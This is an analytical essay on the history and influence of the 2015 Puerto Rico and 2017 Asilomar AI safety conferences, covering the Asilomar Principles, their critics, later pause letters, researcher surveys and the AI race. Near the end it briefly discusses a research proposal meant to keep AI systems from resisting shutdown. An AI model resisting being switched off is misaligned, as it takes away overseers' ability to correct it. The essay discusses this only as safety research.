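Blue and Hogan retell the history of the 1975 conference to criticise its use as a model for AI. They argue that when the people who build a technology meet by invitation to draw up its rules, they also decide which dangers are worth discussing, and the public and its regulators can only react to the result. By 2000 many of the original organisers had doubts too. At a 25th-anniversary meeting, those present agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial money had created conflicts of interest. Berg wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would be too late for this kind of self-government.

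AI in 2017 was already close to that point. Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Baidu all had people on stage at Asilomar, and Musk was both a sponsor and a speaker. FLI published the principles and most of the talks, but only invited guests could vote on the text. Blue and Hogan are right on these points.

Some of their other claims do not fit the record. They write that the people and institutions coordinating the process all had financial interests in AI, although five of the seven committee members held university posts. They also say that much of the conference was about whether to permit innovation, how to get round regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence. They quote a session title as evidence, but the session was about how to update legal systems and international treaties, and its panel included officials of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties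 Union.

They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number Conn gives. The true figure helps their argument, since a smaller meeting is more exclusive.

Blue and Hogan make a more serious mistake about critics of the AI industry. They list Meredith Whittaker among the scholars of AI ethics who were "conspicuously absent", but Conn names her in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, who founded the AI Now Institute with Whittaker later that year to study AI's social effects, is also in the photograph and spoke on the panel about AI and law. The other five scholars Blue and Hogan mention, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on Conn's list. So FLI did invite critics of present-day AI, but only a few, and none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination.

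Blue and Hogan also accuse FLI of using the principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. They think this distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and worsening inequality. The programme and the principles themselves count against this criticism, since only two of the five main sessions were about human-level AI or superintelligence, and only five of the principles are in the longer-term group. People also don't have to be longtermists to worry about extinction, because those who expect dangerous AI within a few decades can worry about people who are alive now.

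One principle does allow for longtermist reasoning. It requires efforts to reduce AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", and expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Lin pointed out that this calculation can mislead when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous. He gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a 0.000001 per cent chance of happening. If it would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives, comparable to a bad bus crash. Including the trillions of people who might otherwise live in the future makes the expected loss large enough to outweigh almost any present problem. The guests at Asilomar voted for the principle without settling whether to count those future people.

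The vague wording also leaves more practical loopholes. Blue and Hogan note that the privacy principle gives people control over data that they "generate", but doesn't mention data that others collect about them. Bill Hibbard of SSEC, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, he argued that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve such ambiguities, and that such trust had proved misplaced many times before.

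### Signatures, resolutions and a call to pause

Nearly 2,300 people had endorsed the principles when Gizmodo Australia reported on them in early 2017. The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hassabis, Musk, Bengio, Hawking and Google's Jeff Dean among the signatories, along with research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not bind their employers.

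In 2018 both houses of California's legislature passed ACR 215, a resolution that supported the principles as "guiding values" but created no legal duties. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) records its formal filing on 7 September. Five years later a member of the state assembly introduced ACR 96, which a California Assembly committee analyst called "virtually identical" to the first resolution. The assembly passed it by 74 votes to none in August 2023, but it stalled in a senate committee, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives its status as "Failed". AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) is almost certainly wrong to list it as enacted on 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the two-year session, when unfinished business lapses, and CalMatters' record shows no senate vote.

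Many other groups wrote principles for AI in the following years. Blue and Hogan mention the Montréal Declaration, Amnesty International's Toronto Declaration and guidelines from a European Union expert group, and they credit FLI's list with helping to set the agenda for such documents. Its influence is hard to judge, because FLI had drawn on earlier lists that later authors could also have used.

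FLI's most prominent use of the principles was in its March 2023 open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter quoted the principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and said this was not happening. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but none of the leading laboratories paused. Unlike any of the 23 principles, it asked for a specific and costly action, and it was easy to see whether a company had complied.

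The geneticists had called for a halt before they met to write rules and before their work had created an industry. FLI called for one six years after its own Asilomar conference, when companies were already competing to sell the technology. Gebru and three other researchers objected to the letter for a different reason, saying that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and diverted attention from the responsibility of the companies that built them.

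FLI went further in 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. More than 106,000 people have signed it. Requiring public buy-in would give the public the kind of say that Blue and Hogan found missing at Asilomar.

### Race Avoidance in 2026

Lin had foreseen the difficulty with the Race Avoidance principle in 2017, when he asked how anyone would get competing teams to cooperate. A company that slows down to test its systems may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The companies might all prefer a slower race, but none can safely slow down first, and the principle doesn't change that because it provides no way to check compliance.

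*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of the leading companies, described the same trap. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

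Then, on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had all been at Asilomar and all called for a slowdown. OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. This collaboration is the closest these companies have come to the active cooperation that the Race Avoidance principle calls for.

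The principle probably deserves little credit. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that the consensus came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology. They attributed some of AI's recent leaps to the competition that the guests at Asilomar had hoped to restrain. They also listed obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, including the profit motive, rivalry with China and opposition from President Trump. Still, fast development does not in itself breach Race Avoidance, which concerns only cutting corners on safety. The guests never defined the safety standards or what counted as cutting corners, so nobody can say with confidence which companies broke the principle.

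On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord's commitments are voluntary, as the Asilomar Principles were.

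## Did the conferences make AI safety respectable, and what lessons have been drawn?

The Asilomar Principles did little to restrain AI companies, and the two conferences owe their reputation mainly to their effect on researchers. Nate Soares made the strongest claim for that effect in July 2015, when he wrote for MIRI that the San Juan meeting was "the turning point". He had expected objections but found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that hard problems lay ahead and that people should work on them together. He thought some people would one day see the conference as the birthplace of the alignment field.

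Soares pointed out that since the Puerto Rico conference, AAAI had held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and Russell and Selman had become research advisers to MIRI. Two other major conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, were about to hold their first sessions on AI safety research. The AAAI workshop is weak evidence of the conference's influence, because it took place later the same January and its organisers must have planned it beforehand. The advisers are better evidence, because Selman had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009 and was a MIRI adviser six months after the Puerto Rico conference.

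Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, called the first conference a "landmark event" and tried to explain why AI researchers had gained political influence. Belfield treated them as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. A standard example is the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Such networks persuade governments most easily when the issue is new and uncertain, when they get involved before the terms of the debate are settled, and when they have good data, access to decision-makers and more unity than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers had met all these conditions, and that their activism in 2015 had shaped how governments and companies later talked about safe and beneficial AI.

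Belfield also listed organisations that the AI community had set up, including OpenAI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profits. But the list doesn't show that the conferences led to these organisations, and its earliest entry, a group working on fairness in machine learning, dates from December 2014, before the first conference. Belfield also attributed much of the researchers' success to a shortage of AI talent, which FLI had not created and which gave researchers bargaining power over their employers. In 2018, for example, Google decided not to renew a military contract after about 3,000 employees protested against it.

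Soares and Belfield both had reasons to credit the conferences. Soares was writing the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser, and MIRI had just won grants from FLI. Belfield worked at CSER, which FLI had credited with helping to fund the San Juan meeting. All three of CSER's founders spoke or sat on panels at Asilomar, according to CSER (2017). Their accounts may still be accurate, but neither was likely to look for evidence that the conferences had been unnecessary.

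### Taboos and common knowledge

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, attended the Asilomar conference and reported that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his study of the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander did not name the speaker because of the conference's confidentiality policy, so nobody can check the story.

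Whether or not the story is true, better arguments about AI would not have solved the problem it describes, because the two men already agreed and each was wrong about what the other thought. A conference can correct that kind of mistake. When a respected speaker calls for an end to the taboo and the audience applauds, everyone hears the applause and knows that everyone else heard it. The audience's support becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that others know, and so on.

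### An invented illustration: ten researchers

Suppose ten researchers all think alignment is worth studying, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. Four of them need three others to speak first, and the remaining six need four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. Nobody speaks, because everyone is waiting for at least three others. An outsider would conclude that nobody in the group cared about alignment.

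Now suppose an organiser gets three of the four boldest researchers to speak from the same stage. The fourth has now heard three others and joins in, which is enough for the person waiting for four speakers. That person becomes the fifth speaker and brings in the one waiting for five, and so on, until the most cautious researcher has heard all nine colleagues and speaks too. All ten have then spoken, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If only two had spoken from the stage, nobody else would have joined them.

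The chain breaks easily. If the researcher waiting for four others to speak had been waiting for five, only four would have spoken and six would have stayed silent, even though everyone's private opinions were the same. So silence is a poor guide to what people believe, and a rush of public support is not much better.

Alexander wrote that the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". A guest with doubts might go along with the apparent consensus, as the postdoc had with the apparent taboo. The 2015 open letter could have had a similar effect on researchers who were not in San Juan, since the first names they saw were Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz.

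This explanation fits only part of the history. Most members of the 2009 panel were openly sceptical and had no private concern to hide. Ending a taboo lets people who are already concerned speak openly, but it doesn't persuade sceptics. A survey before and after each conference could have tested the explanation directly by asking guests what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. FLI published no such survey.

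### What else was changing

Several other developments could have made researchers more willing to speak about AI safety, and most of them began before the first conference. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already a bestseller. In July 2015 Soares named Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman as people who cited it, and he quoted Gates as saying he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

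Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study and Russell's public warning with Hawking also came before the San Juan meeting. Russell would probably have campaigned and founded his centre at Berkeley even without FLI.

Progress in deep learning is the most serious rival explanation, because it affected everyone in the field, including people who had never heard of FLI. In March 2016, between the two conferences, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It won with moves that human masters had dismissed for centuries, and Alexander reported that one master would have "slapped" a student for playing that way. Researchers who followed those games had a reason to think about superhuman AI whether or not FLI had invited them to a conference.

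The conferences clearly deserve credit for the joint letter, Musk's grants and, in part, Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority. The profession's general change of attitude is much harder to attribute to them. It would probably have come anyway as AI systems improved, perhaps a few years later and with fewer trained people ready to do the work.

### What researchers say in surveys

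Support for safety research grew. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, 49 per cent of the researchers who answered wanted society to give it more priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 68 per cent wanted more priority for it. They wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

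Grace ran the AI Impacts survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority, almost the same share as in 2022. The latest round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

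The rise from 49 to 68 per cent spans the Asilomar conference, but the two surveys defined safety differently. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues used a broader definition that covered making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which few engineers would oppose, and warned that this might account for some of the difference. In 2023 Grace and colleagues tried two versions of their own question and found no significant difference between the answers. That makes wording a less likely explanation, though by then many respondents may have had firm ideas about AI safety regardless of the definition they read.

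Even if the surveys had asked exactly the same question each time, they could not have isolated the effect of the conferences. The AI Impacts series began more than a year after San Juan, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. News of the letter and the principles also spread through the whole profession at once, so there is no group of researchers who missed it to compare with the rest. Rapid technical progress and public disputes about biased algorithms and military contracts from 2016 to 2019 may also have changed researchers' views.

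The question is also an imprecise measure of support for safety research. The answers barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Respondents were judging whether safety research should have more priority than it had at the time, so the same 70 per cent could reflect support for a much higher level of priority once the field had grown.

Researchers can also support "AI safety" without sharing Bostrom's worries. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers which problems companies and governments most needed to manage, and the top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. The researchers rated value alignment as less important than the American public did.

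### Did the attention feed a race?

Some people in the field think the attention did more harm than good. Anyone who becomes convinced that AI could be the most powerful technology ever built has a reason to make it safe, but also a reason to build it first.

Their main example is OpenAI, which two of the San Juan guests, Musk and Sutskever, helped to found in December 2015. Musk later said he wanted a non-profit to counter Google's power in AI, so he worked hard to recruit Sutskever, who might otherwise have stayed at Google (Fortune, 2023). *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* traces his motives further back, to the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which persuaded him that AI was dangerous. According to that account, he thought a colony on Mars might offer an escape, but decided to act when Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligence could reach Mars too.

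Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he had hoped the San Juan conference was when powerful people would start to take the danger seriously. Instead, it led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response.

The dispute is about what the main danger is. When OpenAI launched, Musk argued that many AIs would probably be better than a few. That makes sense if the danger is one company or government controlling a powerful system. But if nobody knows how to control such a system, spreading it more widely creates more opportunities for disaster. Alexander made this argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), where he imagined well-meaning elites preventing a monopoly on atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building a bomb.

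OpenAI's founders had considered the danger. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". But the clause would have governed only releases, not the speed of development. A better defence of the founders is that competition had already begun, since Google owned DeepMind by then.

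The link between the conference and OpenAI is also weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, Altman was not in San Juan, and OpenAI launched eleven months after the conference. The charge applies better to the whole effort to publicise AI risk, including Bostrom's book, which Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* names as part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Still, admirers who count every research centre that opened afterwards as a benefit of the conferences should also count OpenAI's part in the race as a possible harm.

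### Lessons for building a field

Alexander described FLI's method at Asilomar with some amusement. In his telling, the organisers offered researchers free food and several days of talk about autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Guests could tell their friends that they had gone to hear about the human Go players AlphaGo was putting out of work, and just happened to be nearby when Musk spoke about superintelligence.

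Covering both near-term and distant concerns gave cautious people an acceptable reason to attend, though it also made it hard to tell afterwards what they had endorsed. By January 2019 FLI no longer needed to combine the two, and it called its next Puerto Rico meeting "Beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person). CSER (2019) explained that this one could look further ahead because other groups were by then working on the safety of present and near-future systems. The meeting began with two days of technical workshops, followed by two and a half days for a broader group on the opportunities and challenges of AGI.

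The excuse would have had little effect if FLI had not first recruited senior insiders to send the invitations. The drawback of relying on insiders is that they have their own interests, as Blue and Hogan complained about Asilomar.

Money also mattered practically, because researchers who change subject need salaries, students and publishable projects, which approval alone does not provide. Alexander noticed that after the calls to break the taboo, people talked about the "lucrative grants" they had won. FLI's grants made a career in the new subject possible, despite the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy.

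Privacy let guests think aloud but left little public record. The Future of Life Institute continued to protect privacy at Asilomar, where it posted talks only with the speaker's approval, according to its conference page.

There is also a case for starting early. At Asilomar, Alexander heard a proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have less reason to resist being switched off, because the person switching it off might understand human values better than it did. The technical guests thought this was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up, which is much easier before an industry has settled on its methods. Belfield's study supports starting early in politics too, because experts lose influence as positions in a debate harden.

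The Singapore Consensus of 2025 set out global research priorities for AI safety, much as the document attached to the 2015 letter had done for a smaller field. But *Expert Survey* (2025) counts it among the overviews that describe the field without ranking its parts, which leaves funders to follow trends or the best-known laboratories. To fill the gap, the survey team asked specialists to rate 105 research areas by importance and likely progress.

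A larger disagreement is about whether experts are the right people to win over. In March 2026 Soares, who had once celebrated a consensus reached by about 80 guests at a private meeting, spoke at a street protest in San Francisco against the AI race. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and argued that the movement had relied for too long on private meetings with researchers, executives and officials. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that safety advocates could not match the industry's money and political influence by persuasion alone, and that they needed allies who were already angry about jobs, surveillance or data centres.

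Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks such an alliance would be a mistake. He regards expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation as the movement's best assets, and fears that a badly run popular campaign would waste both. He also expects a movement that takes up every complaint about AI to drop extinction from its demands. Transformer replies that extinction already ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so the issue may need other causes to get onto the agenda at all. The poll equally supports Leicht's fear, because allies who rank extinction last have little reason to keep campaigning on it once their own demands are met.
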